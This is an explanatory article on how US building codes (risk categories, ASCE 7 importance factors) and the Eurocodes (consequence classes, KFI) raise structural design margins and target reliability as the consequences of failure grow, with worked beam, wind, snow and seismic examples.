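# Importance factors and consequence classes: how design margins grow with the consequences of failure

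## What is a design margin, and how does it relate to the chance of failure?

Building codes in the United States and Europe set the minimum strength a structure must legally have, based partly on how much harm its failure would do. If an office block and an emergency hospital stand on the same street, with the same soil and the same exposure to storms and earthquakes, the code requires the hospital to withstand larger forces. A collapse there would kill patients who cannot walk out and would close the hospital when the town most needed it. Engineers apply this rule by assigning each building a risk category in the United States or a consequence class in Europe.

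The hospital gets a larger design margin, which is the gap between the expected demand on a system and its expected capacity. For a building, the demand is the load from the structure's own weight (dead load), people and furniture (live load), snow, wind and earthquakes. The capacity is the resistance, the greatest load that the structure or one of its parts can carry before it yields, buckles or reaches some other defined limit. Failure occurs when the resistance is smaller than the effect of the load, a definition that *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, a history from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), puts at the root of the modern American rules. An engineer designing a building knows neither quantity exactly, because steel varies from batch to batch and nobody can say how deep the snow will be in thirty years.

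### How a code builds the margin

Codes build up the margin in steps, starting with the values used in the calculation. Engineers use a characteristic value (often called "nominal" in America) for each load and strength, and for wind, snow and material strength this value is usually deliberately cautious. For climatic loads, it is often the load exceeded in only one year in 50 on average (Ellingwood, *A Comparison of General Design and Load Requirements in Building Codes*, 1999). This load has a return period of 50 years, but calling it a "50-year load" is misleading, because a load with a 2% chance of being exceeded each year has a chance of 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, of being exceeded at least once in 50 years. A building must therefore withstand considerably more than its 50-year load. Characteristic material strengths are set low, typically at a value that 95% of specimens exceed.

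The next piece is the partial factor, a multiplier on a load or a divisor on a strength. (American codes multiply the strength by a number below one, which comes to the same thing.) The draft American rule for steel beams that Galambos, in *Load and Resistance Factor Design*, described in 1981 reads

1.2 × dead load + 1.6 × live load ≤ 0.85 × nominal strength

Dead load gets the smaller multiplier because engineers can predict it better. Its coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is about 0.10, compared with about 0.25 for the heaviest live load in 50 years.

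A code can also enlarge the margin by specifying a rarer load, without changing the factors. When Ellingwood compared the North American codes, those of the United States and Canada required essential facilities to withstand the 100-year wind, and Mexico City's required the 200-year wind.

### From the margin to a failure probability

To calculate the chance of failure from any of these factors, one also needs a description of how load and resistance vary. The most convenient is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of a quantity follows a normal distribution (the bell curve). It suits quantities that cannot fall below zero and that vary by percentages more than by fixed amounts.

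Write R for the resistance and Q for the load, and let m_R and m_Q be their medians. Then ln R and ln Q follow bell curves centred on ln m_R and ln m_Q, with standard deviations σ_R and σ_Q. The structure fails when R is less than Q, which is to say when ln R − ln Q is negative. If load and resistance vary independently, this difference follows a bell curve too, with its centre at ln(m_R / m_Q) and a standard deviation of σ = √(σ_R² + σ_Q²). The distance from the centre down to the point of failure, counted in standard deviations, is therefore

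β = ln(m_R / m_Q) / σ

This is the reliability index, and Duke University's *Limit State, Reliability Index, and Safety Factors* (2026) gives the same expression. The failure probability is the share of the bell curve that lies more than β standard deviations below its centre, written Φ(−β), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. Other distributions have no such simple formula, but β still works as a scale. In *Reliability*, the Joint Committee on Structural Safety, an international body that publishes a model code for probabilistic design, defines β from the failure probability as β = −Φ⁻¹(P_f), so any calculated probability has a β.

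Turning the formula round gives the ratio of median resistance to median load that a design needs:

m_R / m_Q = exp(βσ)

If σ is 0.2, meaning that load and resistance together have a spread of roughly 20%, a β of 3.8 requires a ratio of exp(0.76), or 2.14, and the failure probability is about 7 in 100,000. A β of 4.3 requires a ratio of exp(0.86), or 2.36, and the probability falls to about 9 in a million. These β values are the European targets, over 50 years, for ordinary buildings and for buildings whose failure would have high consequences. The second design is only about 10% stronger than the first, yet its calculated chance of failure is more than eight times smaller. Small increases in strength can have such large calculated effects because the tail of a bell curve falls steeply.

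A worked example from Galambos connects the formula to the partial factors. A steel floor beam is continuous over two spans, with a basic live load of 50 pounds per square foot, the American figure for offices. The live load drops to 30 because so large a floor is seldom full everywhere at once, and the dead load is 57.5. The factors in the draft rule then require a strength about 1.57 times the unfactored load. The real gap is wider, because steel tends to be stronger than its specification and beams of this kind carry more than theory predicts. With the section Galambos chose, the mean strength was about 1.8 times the mean load. The coefficients of variation were 0.13 for the strength and 0.11 for the load, so σ was about 0.17 and β was 3.5. The older method, which used a single factor of safety, led to a beam weighing 62 pounds per foot instead of 50, with a β of 5.6. Taken literally,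 these values mean that about a quarter more steel cut the failure probability from roughly 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million.

### How small a probability, and how large a margin

Someone first has to choose β, which sets the tolerable probability, the highest probability of a given harm that a rule or decision-maker accepts. When a code adopts such a β for a class of structures, engineers call it the target reliability. Someone else can then calculate the margin that achieves it, which depends as much on the uncertainty σ as on β. According to NIST, the American load and resistance factors reflect both uncertainty in strength and load and, through the target reliability, the consequences of failure.

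The consequences of failure affect the choice of β. JCSS's *Target Reliability* puts offices in a class with moderate consequences and hospitals in one with large consequences. Where extra safety costs a normal amount, it suggests an annual failure probability of about 1 in 100,000 for an office and half that for a hospital. The margin each building needs to meet that probability depends on how well its engineers know the loads and materials.

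| Combined uncertainty σ | Ratio needed for β = 3.8 | Ratio needed for β = 4.3 | Extra strength for the higher target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.46 | 1.54 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 2.14 | 2.36 | 11% |
| 0.4 | 4.57 | 5.58 | 22% |

A hospital with well-understood loads (σ of 0.1) needs a smaller margin than an office with moderately understood loads (σ of 0.2), even though the hospital's target is stricter. If a designer keeps a margin of 2.14 because it has always worked, but σ is 0.4 instead of 0.2, β drops to 1.9 and the failure probability rises from 7 in 100,000 to about 3 in 100.

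American snow loads show the same effect. Until recently the US load standard, ASCE 7, multiplied each place's 50-year snow load by 1.6. The 2022 edition instead sets the load at each site so that the failure probability is the same everywhere, and *Ground Snow Loads for ASCE 7-22* (Maguire, Bean and colleagues, 2022) explains why this moved design loads in opposite directions in different cities. Minneapolis and Baltimore have recorded very similar maximum snow loads. Minneapolis gets heavy snow most winters, so its extreme years are not far above its typical ones. In Baltimore the snow usually melts between storms, but occasionally a great deal falls in a very short time. Baltimore's design load for an ordinary building rose from 40 pounds per square foot (25 times 1.6) to 60, while the load in places like Minneapolis may fall. The ratio between the loads for different risk categories also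 now varies with the local climate, as one would expect if a step in β multiplies the margin by an amount that depends on σ.

Uncertainty also influences the tolerable probability of failure, because it affects the cost of reducing that probability. Where the coefficient of variation of load or resistance exceeds 40%, as it often does for earthquakes and accidents, JCSS advises a lower reliability target because reaching a high one would be prohibitively expensive. Where both coefficients are below 10%, it advises a higher target because the extra safety takes very little effort. In principle, the expected service life should also count. Most codes leave all this implicit and vary the target only with the consequences of failure, according to *Reliability-based verification of limit states for geotechnical structures* (van Den Eijnden, Knuuti and colleagues, 2024), which gives guidance for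 the new generation of European codes.

### One year or fifty

A failure probability is meaningful only for a stated period, which engineers call the reference period. European tables give ordinary buildings a β of 3.8 for 50 years and 4.7 for one year, and Holický (2017) treats the two as the same level of reliability. A β of 4.7 corresponds to a failure probability of about 1.3 in a million per year. Over 50 years, this adds up to about 6.5 in 100,000, which matches the 50-year β of 3.8.

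But adding up the years like this assumes that failure in one year is independent of failure in another. In *Annual reliability requirements for bridges and viaducts*, de Vries, Steenbergen and Maljaars (2023) object that for real structures, much of the uncertainty comes from things that do not change from year to year. The worst storm and the heaviest traffic vary each year, but the strength of the concrete and the bridge's own weight do not. A weak bridge will therefore tend to fail early if it fails at all. In their calculation for a concrete bridge, with self-weight making up 70% of the load and no deterioration, the annual chance of failure was highest at the start of the bridge's life and fell as the bridge survived. If nothing varied over time, the 50-year probability of failure would equal the one-year probability.

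For foundations, retaining walls and similar works, van Den Eijnden and colleagues match the 50-year target of 3.8 with an annual β of 3.9, 4.2 or 4.5, depending on how much the varying loads contribute. These values correspond to annual failure probabilities from about 5 in 100,000 down to 3 in a million. One remedy is to state every target for a single year, as *Reliability levels obtained by Eurocode partial factor design*, a study covering many materials and types of load, recommends.

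Reference periods also complicate comparisons between American and European figures. ASCE 7 gives ordinary buildings a β of 3.0 for failures that develop gradually, and Maguire and colleagues pair it with an annual failure probability of 3 in 100,000. But Φ(−3.0) is about 1.3 in 1,000, so the two figures agree only if the β covers 50 years and the probability covers one. The American 3.0 should therefore be compared with the European 50-year value of 3.8 rather than the one-year value of 4.7.

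Much of the 0.8 gap in β between the European and American 50-year targets probably comes from the statistical assumptions behind them, so it doesn't show that ordinary American buildings fail nearly twenty times as often as European ones. The calculations behind the European targets used the normal distribution for varying loads, for simplicity, while the American ones mostly used extreme-value distributions, which make very heavy loads more likely. The same beam gets a higher β with the normal distribution. When researchers have run the same kind of analysis on existing codes from both continents, many beams and columns have had similar β values. Ellingwood reports typical values of 2.5 to 3.0 over 50 years, or about 3.2 to 4.0 for one year, in both North America and Western Europe.

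### Why the probabilities are only nominal

Since a change of distribution can move β that much, 7 in 100,000 should not be read as a prediction of how many buildings will fall down. The calculation depends on the far tails of the distributions, where there are hardly any observations. For example, American snow records cover well under 150 years, and in many places under 50. Maguire and colleagues have to extrapolate from them to a failure that should happen about once in 30,000 years. The targets in the codes also mostly concern a single beam, column or connection failing in one particular way, and a building has many of these, only some of which can take over a neighbour's load.

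Other omissions make real structures safer than their β suggests. Designers round dimensions up, size a whole row of members for the worst-placed one, and ignore the reserve that steel has after it first yields. Van Den Eijnden and colleagues call this hidden safety, and they note that observed failure rates, leaving aside human mistakes, are generally lower than calculated ones. But the calculation also leaves out gross error, which means human mistakes in design, construction or use. According to *Influence of human error on structural reliability*, these mistakes cause the clear majority of failures, rather than freak loads or weak materials. Galambos was content to use β to compare designs, materials or types of load, and that is the safest way to read it.

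## How do American codes make a hospital stronger than an office?

American engineers look up a building's use in a table, read off a risk category from I to IV, and apply the loads and limits for that category, rather than choosing a β for each building. The table is in the International Building Code (IBC), a model code that the International Code Council (ICC) revises every three years. States and cities adopt the code as law, sometimes with changes. For the loads, the IBC refers engineers to ASCE 7, which the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) publishes.

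The 2024 IBC uses ASCE 7-22, which is still the current edition of that standard. A bookseller's listing, Intertek Inform's *ASCE/SEI 7:2022*, shows two supplements to it from 2023 and a third from 2025. STRUCTURE magazine's *FAQ on SEI Standards* explains that the 2023 supplements appeared too late for the 2024 IBC and go into the 2027 IBC. The publisher's page, ICC's *2027 International Building Code*, gave mid-October 2026 as the date for print copies. The 2027 code's main change to the role of risk categories concerns floods.

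### How a building gets its category

Category I is for buildings whose failure would endanger few people, such as barns and minor storage sheds. Category II covers everything the table does not list in another category, including most offices, shops and apartment blocks.

A building that holds many people goes into category III. Palm Beach County, which reproduces an older edition of the table, sets the threshold at more than 300 people for places of public assembly, more than 250 for schools, and more than 5,000 for most other uses, including offices. A building also goes into category III if it contains enough toxic or explosive material to threaten the public, and into category IV if it contains enough highly toxic material. The rest of category IV consists mainly of buildings that a community needs after a disaster, such as fire stations, emergency shelters and emergency hospitals.

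These steps are coarse. A hall for 400 people and a stadium for 60,000 are both in category III, so they have the same importance factor.

Before the 2024 code, a hospital belonged in category IV only if it offered emergency surgery or emergency treatment. Other hospitals were in category III, and a small nursing home could be in category II with the offices. The 2024 code moved all of them to category IV, provided they give round-the-clock medical care to more than five people who could not get out by themselves. Showalter and Hyde (2024), in *2024 IBC Significant Structural Changes Risk Categories (IBC Chapter 16)*, explain that staff very rarely evacuate a hospital, because some patients are under anaesthetic. Staff instead move patients between fire compartments inside the building, and they cannot quickly set up the same services somewhere else. Patients are therefore in danger if the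 hospital stands but cannot operate. For the same reason, the code moved most jails, where locked doors hold people in, and public water and power utilities to category IV. Dialysis centres, urgent-care clinics and medical offices generally keep their earlier categories.

A building with several uses takes the highest category that any of them requires. A structurally separate wing also takes the hospital's category if people must pass through it to reach or leave the hospital, or if it supplies the hospital's power or plumbing.

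The code assumes one person for every 200 square feet of parking garage, so a garage of more than a million square feet exceeded the 5,000-person threshold and fell into category III. Nobody expects that many people to be in a garage when an earthquake strikes, and the 2024 code moved nearly all garages back to category II. The lists that assign buildings to categories involve a good deal of judgement. ASCE's commentary, which Showalter and Hyde quote, calls acceptable risk "an issue of public policy rather than purely a technical one". Communities can change the lists, and owners can choose a higher category than the code requires.

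### Earthquakes and the factor Ie

When the ground moves sideways, a building's mass lags behind, and the structure has to carry the resulting horizontal force. Engineers call the total force at ground level the base shear. ASCE 7 sets it at Cs × W, where W is the weight of the building and

Cs = SDS / (R / Ie)

SDS is the design acceleration for short, stiff buildings at the site, as a fraction of gravity. R accounts for ductility, the ability to bend and yield without breaking. A structure that stayed elastic would have to resist the full SDS × W. Engineers may design a ductile structure for a fraction of that force because it can absorb the shaking by deforming, though the deformation damages it. Ie is the importance factor, which is 1.0 for categories I and II, 1.25 for category III and 1.5 for category IV.

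As an example, an office and a hospital might each weigh 10 million pounds and stand on neighbouring sites where SDS is 1.0, a value typical of places with strong earthquakes. Both are too short to qualify for the reduction ASCE 7 allows for taller buildings, which sway more slowly. Both have buckling-restrained braces, which are diagonal steel bars in casings that stop them from bowing sideways. R is 8 for this type of bracing. For the office, Cs is 1.0/8, or 0.125, so the base shear is 1.25 million pounds. For the hospital, R/Ie is 5.33 and Cs is 0.1875, so the base shear is 1.875 million pounds.

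Dividing R by an Ie of 1.5 has the same result as multiplying the load by 1.5, but it shows that the factor is meant to limit reliance on ductility. In the same earthquake, a hospital's designers may rely on only two-thirds as much ductility as an office's. FEMA's *NEHRP Recommended Seismic Provisions for New Buildings and Other Structures* (2020), from which ASCE 7 takes most of its earthquake rules, describes the factor as a way of limiting damage.

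The design earthquake behind SDS is two-thirds as strong as the one the code uses to judge collapse, the risk-targeted maximum considered earthquake, or MCER. Despite its name, the MCER is not the strongest earthquake possible. In most of the country, its shaking is slightly weaker than the level with a 2% chance of being exceeded in 50 years. In the example, the MCER acceleration is 1.5 times gravity. The force on an office that stayed elastic would then be 12 times its design force. For a hospital it would be 8 times, the same ratio as for the office in the design earthquake. An Ie of 1.5 cancels the two-thirds, so engineers in effect design a category IV building as if the MCER were its design earthquake.

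FEMA states how buildings designed to these rules should perform. The table also gives the ASCE 7 drift limits for most buildings of more than four storeys. Drift is the distance one floor moves sideways relative to the floor below.

| Risk category | Ie | Drift limit (share of storey height) | Chance of collapse in the MCER | Chance that a non-critical member fails in the MCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
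| II | 1.0 | 2.0% | 10% | 25% |
| III | 1.25 | 1.5% | 5% | 15% |
| IV | 1.5 | 1.0% | 2.5% | 9% |

Most category I buildings follow the category II rules, and some need no earthquake design. The last column covers members whose failure could hurt a few people without bringing down the building.

The collapse probabilities closely match the importance factors under two assumptions. The first, taken from ASCE 7, is that the shaking at which a building collapses follows a lognormal distribution with a spread σ of 0.6. A 10% chance of collapse then puts the MCER 1.28 standard deviations below the median collapse level. The second is that a building 1.5 times as strong can survive 1.5 times as much shaking. This increases the distance by ln(1.5)/0.6, or 0.68, to 1.96 standard deviations and lowers the chance of collapse to 2.5%. The same calculation with a factor of 1.25 gives 4.9%. The second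 assumption is weaker because collapse also depends on how a building is detailed and how its damage spreads.

For ordinary buildings, the seismologists and engineers who draw the maps set the MCER at each site so that a building with a 10% chance of collapsing in that shaking has a 1% chance of collapsing in any earthquake over 50 years. Near very active faults, this method would give extremely high accelerations, so the standard caps the MCER at a cautious estimate of the shaking from the fault's characteristic earthquake. The 50-year chance of collapse there is therefore higher than 1%. FEMA's reasons for the cap include cost and a lack of experience showing that designing for such extreme shaking is necessary. FEMA also expects real collapse rates everywhere to be lower than the calculated ones, partly because the calculation ignores the help from columns and beams outside the bracing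 system.

Drift can affect the hospital's design more than the base shear does. On a storey 13 feet high, the office is allowed to move 3.1 inches and the hospital 1.6. The hospital's engineers calculate its drift from forces 1.5 times as large, but under ASCE 7 they then divide the result by Ie, so the same frame would have the same calculated drift in either building. To meet a limit half the office's, the hospital needs a frame roughly twice as stiff, which in many designs also makes it more than 1.5 times as strong.

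The category also affects the quality of construction. ASCE 7 combines it with the strength of shaking at the site to assign a seismic design category from A to F. This determines the methods of analysis, the detailing of joints and the structural systems that engineers may use. At a site where SDS is 0.4, an office falls in category C and a hospital in the stricter category D. Some authorities also check the design and construction of important buildings more closely to catch human mistakes, which load multipliers are not meant to cover.

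### Wind: a separate map for each category

Wind loads used to have their own importance factor. In the 2005 edition of ASCE 7, engineers took a 50-year wind speed from a single map and calculated the pressure from the square of that speed. They then multiplied the pressure by a load factor of 1.6 and an importance factor, which was 1.0 for an office and 1.15 for a hospital. Since 2010, they have taken the speed from a separate map for their building's category and used a load factor of 1.0. *Lost in Load Factors?* (Zhou and Fong, 2026) describes the old method as inconsistent with the one for earthquakes, which already started from a very rare event.

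Away from hurricane coasts, the change altered the presentation more than the loads. Zhou and Fong use a relation that Peterka and Shahid fitted to American wind records in 1998, in which the ratio of the T-year wind speed to the 50-year speed is

V_T / V_50 = 0.36 + 0.1 ln(12T)

For a return period of 700 years, the ratio is 1.26 and its square is 1.60, the old load factor. For 1,700 years, the square is 1.83, almost exactly 1.6 × 1.15, so engineers who multiplied by 1.15 were in effect designing for about a 1,700-year wind. The relation does not hold where hurricanes produce the rarest winds. The maps work better there because they include hurricane speeds directly.

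The 2010 edition of ASCE 7 put categories III and IV on the same 1,700-year map. McAllister, Wang and Ellingwood (2018), in *Determining Mean Recurrence Intervals*, recommended 3,000 years for category IV, and the standard has used that figure since 2016. Using the return periods for the four categories and newer data on wind direction, they found that buildings outside the tropics are about as reliable against wind as against gravity loads, whereas earlier calculations had put their reliability against wind lower.

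In *Basic design wind speed*, New York City's code gives one speed for each category. The last column below shows the square of the ratio of the speeds, which gives the effect on pressure.

| Risk category | Return period (years) | Chance of being exceeded in 50 years | New York design speed (mph) | Pressure relative to category II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 300 | 15% | 110 | 0.88 |
| II | 700 | 7% | 117 | 1.00 |
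| III | 1,700 | 3% | 127 | 1.18 |
| IV | 3,000 | 1.6% | 132 | 1.27 |

A New York hospital must therefore withstand 27% more wind pressure than an office next door, up from 15% under the old factor. Over 50 years, the wind is less than a quarter as likely to exceed the hospital's design speed as the office's.

Estimates of such rare wind speeds are imprecise. Outside hurricane regions, ASCE's *Wind Hazard Maps for Long Return Periods* gives a standard error of 7 to 9 mph for the 700-year wind and 9 to 11 mph for the 3,000-year wind, with similar errors expected on hurricane coasts. The design wind speeds for New York's office and hospital differ by 15 mph, which is not much larger than these errors.

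Certain liquefied natural gas plants must withstand the 10,000-year wind, which is more than category IV requires. The insurer FM Global ignores risk categories and asks for the same increase on every roof and its cladding. Zhou and Fong estimate that this is equivalent to designing for about the 8,800-year wind. FM aims to prevent property losses, and losing a warehouse roof can cost an insurer as much as losing a school's.

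ASCE 7-22 also introduced tornado loads. According to E2G's *Updates to ASCE 7 and the Impact on Equipment Standards*, they apply only to structures in categories III and IV that are east of the Rocky Mountains, where the mapped tornado speed exceeds 60 mph. An office therefore has no tornado requirement. The 2027 IBC will also require essential facilities in tornado-prone regions to have windows that resist flying debris.

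### The target reliabilities, and why snow lost its multiplier

ASCE 7 bases its loads for wind, snow and gravity on a table of target reliabilities. Each entry below gives β for 50 years, then the matching annual probability of failure.

| Kind of failure | I | II | III | IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual, without widespread damage | 2.5 (1.25 in 10,000) | 3.0 (3 in 100,000) | 3.25 (1.25 in 100,000) | 3.5 (5 in a million) |
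| Either sudden or leading to widespread damage | 3.0 (3 in 100,000) | 3.5 (5 in a million) | 3.75 (2 in a million) | 4.0 (7 in 10 million) |
| Sudden and leading to widespread damage | 3.5 (5 in a million) | 4.0 (7 in 10 million) | 4.25 (2.5 in 10 million) | 4.5 (1 in 10 million) |

The table sets the target β by what the building is for (columns) and how a failure would unfold (rows). Going from an office to a hospital adds 0.5 to β, and so does going down one row. An office connection that could snap without warning therefore has the same target as a hospital beam that would sag visibly before failing.

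A hospital's category makes it stronger against storms and earthquakes, but gives its floors no additional margin against people and furniture. The load factors, 1.2 for dead load and 1.6 for live load, are the same in every category. The basic live load for a patient's room is 40 pounds per square foot, less than the 50 for an office.

The targets for earthquakes are separate and much looser. A 1% chance of collapse in 50 years is several times the chance of about 1.3 in 1,000 that corresponds to a β of 3.0, even though the first is for the collapse of a building and the second is for the failure of one member. FEMA attributes the gap largely to the high cost of earthquake protection where the hazard is severe.

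ASCE 7-22 applied the β targets most directly to snow loads. Earlier editions multiplied the snow load by an importance factor of 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2 for categories I to IV, in addition to the load factor of 1.6. But a fixed multiplier doesn't raise β by the same amount everywhere. In the lognormal formula, raising the strength by 20% adds ln(1.2)/σ to β, where σ is the combined uncertainty. The target table calls for a gain of 0.5 for a hospital, but the gain would be 0.9 where σ is 0.2, as it might be in a place like Minneapolis, and only 0.3 where σ is 0.6, as it might be in a place like Baltimore.

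Maguire and colleagues removed the multiplier by working backwards from the target. At each of nearly 8,000 measurement sites, they fitted a distribution to the yearly maximum snow loads, choosing one flexible enough to represent places with rare, extreme winters. They then simulated a steel roof beam many times, varying both the snow load and the steel's strength, until they found the design load that gave the beam the required β. Repeating this for each risk category produced four maps, with no fixed ratio between them. The return period of the design load also varies, and is shorter where snow is more erratic, because the variation in the steel adds little to the risk there.

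Following the maps seems to cost little. Even in Baltimore, where the load on ordinary buildings rose by half, Maguire and colleagues estimated that the change added about 1% to the total cost of two metal buildings, a type unusually sensitive to snow. ASCE 7-22 dropped the importance factors for ice in the same way, so Ie is the only importance factor left in the standard's main table.

A similar objection applies to Ie, which roughly halves the chance of collapse with each step up in category, but only for one level of shaking, the MCER. Over 50 years, a building may experience many different levels, and how much Ie lowers the hospital's chance of collapse depends on how quickly strong shaking becomes rarer at its site. If shaking 1.5 times as strong is always a third as frequent, a hospital that can survive 1.5 times as much shaking as the office has a third of the office's chance of collapse.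 If the stronger shaking is two-thirds as frequent, the hospital has two-thirds of the office's chance, for the same 50% increase in force. FEMA acknowledges that the chance of collapse over 50 years differs from site to site, and for categories III and IV it says only that the chance is below 1%.

### Floods

Until 2023, ASCE 7 based flood design for every risk category on the 100-year flood, which has a 39% chance of being exceeded in 50 years. Supplement 2 now requires all buildings outside category I to use the 500-year floodplain, the trade magazine ENR reports. A 500-year flood has about a 10% chance of being exceeded over the same period. ASCE (2023) called this the most significant change to the flood rules since the standard began. The 2027 IBC adopts the wider floodplain and ties both the height and the strength of a building to its risk category. Unlike the flood rules, the snow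 rules already distinguished between categories before they were revised, and the revision made the distinction finer.

### Staying open after the earthquake

A hospital's structure can survive an earthquake, yet the building can be unusable because its pipes have burst or its generator has fallen over. Category IV therefore has a second aim that categories II and III lack, which is to keep the building's essential functions working after the design earthquake. According to FEMA, this means the building must be safe to occupy, people must be able to get in and out, and the equipment needed for essential work must run. Water pipes may leak slightly, and equipment not needed in an emergency may break, as long as it doesn't interfere with the rest.

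To keep a hospital working after an earthquake, engineers limit the structure's drift to 1%, which protects the walls, pipes and lifts that connect one floor to another. FEMA notes that the need to keep working often governs the design of a category IV building more than the risk of collapse does. Components have a separate importance factor, which is 1.5 for equipment that an essential facility needs in order to operate. This factor requires stronger anchors and braces. Manufacturers or engineers must also show, through shaking tests, past experience or analysis, that the important equipment will work after the design earthquake.

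This separates categories III and IV more sharply than their importance factors do. A large school gets a stronger frame than an office, but Showalter and Hyde point out that the requirements for its pipes, ceilings and equipment are the same. Either building could be out of use for weeks or months after an earthquake. The difference between categories III and IV was the main reason for moving nursing homes and the rest of the hospitals to category IV in 2024.

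The functionality requirement calls for a "high probability" of keeping essential functions in the design earthquake, but FEMA gives no figure because engineers cannot yet predict this kind of performance well enough. Prediction is difficult because a hospital's systems depend on each other. An emergency generator needs its battery, fuel tank, fuel lines and exhaust, and the failure of any one of them can stop it. A single broken pipe can flood an operating theatre. Testing each piece of equipment separately does not show whether the whole network will survive, and FEMA says that experience data to confirm the present rules are lacking. Hospitals have often kept going after earthquakes because their staff improvised, but FEMA does not accept improvisation as a substitute for meeting the goal.

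The next editions may separate the two aims altogether. In ENR's *Report to Congress Calls for Framework to Cut Post-Quake Recovery Time*, Ronald Hamburger, who chaired the ASCE 7-22 committee, says that planning for recovery could change the risk categories. A hospital ranks high both for the lives at stake and for how soon people need it back, but other buildings may rank high on only one. Barrett's *Community Resilience is Now at the Center of Modern Model Building Code* describes plans to put rules for this "functional recovery" into the 2026 edition of FEMA's provisions. According to EERI's *2026 NEHRP Recommended Seismic Provisions*, the provisions are expected to pass into ASCE 7-28 and then into the 2030 IBC.

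## How do the Eurocodes tie safety to the consequences of failure?

European engineers also start from a table of classes, but theirs leads first to a target reliability. A country can then ask designers to meet the target with stronger structures, closer checking or both. The rules are in EN 1990, the first volume of the Eurocodes, which are design standards from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN). The standards bodies of 34 countries have to adopt the Eurocodes, but each country makes its own decisions about safety in a national annex, so most of the numbers in EN 1990 are recommendations.

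CEN published the first generation of EN 1990 in 2002 and the second in 2023. Countries may keep the old version until March 2028.

### From a class to a load multiplier

Annex B of the older version, which BSI's *BS EN 1990:2002+A1:2005* (2005) reproduces for Britain, links consequences to strength. The engineer picks a consequence class according to the harm a failure would do. Each consequence class has a matching reliability class, which has a minimum β and a multiplier, KFI, that raises or lowers the design loads.

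| Consequence class | Typical structures | Reliability class | β for 50 years | Failure probability over 50 years | KFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC1 | Greenhouses, farm buildings that people seldom enter | RC1 | 3.3 | 5 in 10,000 | 0.9 |
| CC2 | Homes, offices | RC2 | 3.8 | 7 in 100,000 | 1.0 |
| CC3 | Grandstands, concert halls | RC3 | 4.3 | 9 in a million | 1.1 |

A structure belongs in CC1 only if its failure would endanger few lives and also do little economic, social or environmental damage. One kind of severe harm is enough for CC3, the top class, so a structure that nobody enters can still be in it if its loss would be ruinous. Engineers may also put a single column or beam in a different class from the rest of the building.

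The Eurocode class descriptions are much vaguer than the American ones. They don't specify numbers of people or single out buildings that a town needs after a disaster. Hospitals are not listed separately, so their class depends on the national annex or the engineer's judgement.

### One beam in three classes

Take a steel floor beam that spans 6 metres and carries a permanent load of 20 kilonewtons per metre (kN/m) and a variable load of 12. (A kilonewton is roughly the weight of 100 kilograms.) The recommended partial factors are 1.35 for permanent loads and 1.5 for variable ones. In CC2, the design load is therefore

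1.35 × 20 + 1.5 × 12 = 45 kN/m

KFI multiplies both factors, so the design load is 40.5 kN/m in CC1 and 49.5 kN/m in CC3. For a beam resting on a support at each end, the largest bending moment is the load times the span squared, divided by 8. The section modulus measures how well the shape of a beam's cross-section resists bending. The beam needs a section modulus equal to the largest bending moment divided by the strength of the steel, here 275 N/mm².

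| Class | Design load (kN/m) | Bending moment (kN·m) | Section modulus needed (cm³) | Smallest standard beam that is strong enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC1 | 40.5 | 182 | 663 | IPE 330 (804 cm³) |
| CC2 | 45.0 | 203 | 736 | IPE 330 (804 cm³) |
| CC3 | 49.5 | 223 | 810 | IPE 360 (1,019 cm³) |

The required strength is 10% lower in CC1 than in CC2 and 10% higher in CC3, but steel beams come in fixed sizes. With these loads, CC1 and CC2 get the same beam. That beam falls less than 1% short of the CC3 requirement, so CC3 needs a larger one that is 27% stronger and 16% heavier. Concrete beams follow the multiplier more closely because engineers can adjust the reinforcement in finer steps.

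KFI applies only to loads that make failure more likely. If a roof's own weight helps to hold it down in a storm, the engineer does not multiply that weight by KFI. KFI also does not apply to limits for sagging or vibration, or to the calculations for fire, explosions and earthquakes. The first-generation earthquake rules, in Eurocode 8, have a separate importance factor, with a recommended value of 1.4 for hospitals, close to the American 1.5. KFI does apply to the weight of people and furniture, so a CC3 floor has to carry 10% more than the same floor in CC2. In the American system, a hospital's category does not increase the load its floors are designed to carry.

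### How much safety 10% buys

The table in Annex B pairs a 10% increase in load with a β step of 0.5. Whether the two match depends on the combined uncertainty σ. In the lognormal formula, raising the median resistance by 10% adds

ln(1.1) / σ = 0.095 / σ

to β. For this to equal 0.5, σ has to be about 0.19. The step down to CC1 needs a slightly larger σ of 0.21, because a cut from 1.0 to 0.9 is proportionally bigger than a rise from 1.0 to 1.1.

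| Combined uncertainty σ | Gain in β from 10% more strength | Fall in failure probability, starting from β = 3.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.95 | 72-fold |
| 0.19 | 0.50 | 8.5-fold |
| 0.30 | 0.32 | 3.8-fold |
| 0.40 | 0.24 | 2.7-fold |

A σ of 0.19 is reasonable for an ordinary floor. Galambos's steel beam had a σ of about 0.17, for which 10% more strength adds 0.56 to β. On a light roof in a place with erratic snowfall, σ could easily be 0.4, and KFI would then raise β by less than half the intended step. The multiplier therefore raises β most where engineers already know the loads well, a weakness it shares with the old American importance factor for snow. As a result, structures in the same European class can have quite different reliabilities.

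### Checking the design and the building work

According to a note below the table in Annex B, measures other than KFI, mainly quality control, are normally preferable for the highest class, RC3. An extra 10% on the loads gives some protection against unusually heavy snow or slightly weak steel, but little against gross errors, such as a designer forgetting a load or a contractor leaving out half the reinforcement.

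Annex B therefore pairs each reliability class with a level of design supervision and a level of site inspection.

| Reliability class | Who checks the design | Who inspects the building work |
|---|---|---|
| RC1 | The person who prepared it | The people doing the work |
| RC2 | Other people, following the organisation's own procedures | The organisation, following its own procedures |
| RC3 | A different organisation | A third party |

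A country may also grade designers and checkers by competence and experience, and reserve the more critical structures for the higher grades. Owners can also control the load itself, for instance by limiting how many people enter a large hall or by clearing its roof after heavy snow.

A structure's design strength and level of checking need not rise together. Annex B mentions lighting poles and masts that might be in RC1 for economy but still receive a higher level of supervision. This makes sense if a manufacturer uses one design for thousands of poles, since one careful check costs far less than extra steel in every pole. The annex also lets engineers use a smaller partial factor for a material if inspection is stricter than the class requires. BSI describes this as compensation that keeps reliability the same, since better inspection leaves less uncertainty for the factor to cover.

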